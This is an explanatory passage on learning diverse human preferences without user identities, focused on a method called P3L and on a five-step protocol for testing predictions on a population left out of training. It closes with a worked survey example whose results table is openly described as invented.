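Most of the methods described so far need to know which choices came from the same person, and many datasets don't record this. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, which doesn't need this information. For each choice, P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions $w_j$ along which these differences vary most. It keeps each direction and its reverse, so the model can also represent someone who dislikes what others like.

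A new user's weight on each direction is

$$k_j\propto\exp\Big(\text{average of }\log\sigma\big(w_j\cdot[\phi(\text{chosen})-\phi(\text{rejected})]\big)\Big).$$

If one direction gives the user's choices a typical probability of 80 per cent and another gives them 40 per cent, the first gets twice the weight. The formula uses an average, so more answers make the weights less noisy but not more extreme.

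Kalra and colleagues report that P3L generalises to "out-of-distribution" users. They simulated users of two control tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a car. Each user cared about a single objective, such as moving the arm to one of four targets or driving fast. The researchers trained on some of the users, then adapted to a new user with 30 comparisons. Without user identities, P3L predicted 94 per cent of the new users' choices on the arm task and 78 per cent on the driving task. Variational preference learning predicted 42 and 43 per cent, but on the arm task it predicted only 52 per cent even for users in training, which is close to guessing.

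The test includes preferences missing from training, but they were easy to generalize to. Some of the arm's targets conflict directly with others, so the reverse of a familiar preference may come close to describing a missing one. An embedding of the arm's movements should also capture where it moved. A human population that cares about an unmeasured quality of language is a harder case. Principal component analysis is also likely to drop a quality that rarely varies between the options, because it keeps the directions with the most variation.

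Collecting data anonymously could bring in people who don't want a company to track their answers. But if developers can't tell who made which choices, they can't leave a community out of training to test how well the model predicts its members' preferences.

### A test for missing populations

A test of whether a model can serve a missing population needs five steps:

1. Leave out a whole region or community, not random groups. Also remove its members' answers from any other group they belong to.
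2. Keep the test questions out of training for every group.
3. Repeat the test without adaptation, and again with the context answers of a different group. If the model receives a name, swap the name, since most of the improvement that Cao and colleagues measured survived a wrong country name.
4. Report the result for each group separately, with its margin of error.
5. Before using the model, collect fresh labels from the population itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 independent labels measure accuracy to within 10 points.

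Suppose a developer has yes/no survey answers from 14 countries and wants to predict opinions in Kenya, which isn't one of them. The developer decides in advance to use the predictions only if their average error is clearly below 10 percentage points. For each region in turn, the program trains without that region's countries, adapts to each of them with 15 answers, and predicts 100 questions that were not in training. These invented results are average errors in percentage points:

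| Country | Region left out | No adaptation | Own answers | Another country's answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English-speaking | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | English-speaking | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Australia | English-speaking | 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| New Zealand | English-speaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Germany | Europe | 10 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| France | Europe | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
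| Spain | Europe | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Brazil | Latin America | 11 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Argentina | Latin America | 10 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| India | Asia | 14 | 12 | 15 | 2 |
| China | Asia | 16 | 13 | 17 | 3 |
| Japan | Asia | 13 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| Nigeria | Africa | 15 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Egypt | Africa | 16 | 18 | 17 | −2 |

Adaptation lowers the average error across all 14 countries from 11.2 to 8.6 points, which would meet the requirement. But most of the improvement comes from the nine countries in the Americas, Europe and Oceania. In the two African countries, which are closer to the intended use, the errors are 15 and 18 points.

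If the difference between two methods' errors on a single question has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gain over 100 independent questions has a margin of error of about 2 points. Nigeria's gain is then between −2 and 2. Adapting the model to Nigeria's own answers also worked hardly better than adapting it to another country's, so the model learned little from them. Egypt's result suggests that adaptation does harm, but with 14 independent 95 per cent confidence intervals, there is about an even chance that at least one misses the true value. The table gives the developer no evidence that adaptation would improve predictions for Kenya, but it doesn't establish that adaptation would harm them.

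The table may understate how well the final model will do in Kenya, because that model can train on all 14 countries, including Nigeria and Egypt. To check, the developer surveys a random sample of 400 Kenyan adults, uses 15 of the questions for adaptation and keeps 85 for the test. The average error is 12 points with adaptation and 13 without, each with a margin of about 2. Sampling error can't explain errors this large, since each measured share has a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

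Neither version meets the requirement, so the developer doesn't use the predictions in Kenya. The developer can still use the 100 measured answers directly and add them to the next model's training data. Testing that model on Kenya will then require new Kenyan answers to questions that were not in its training data.
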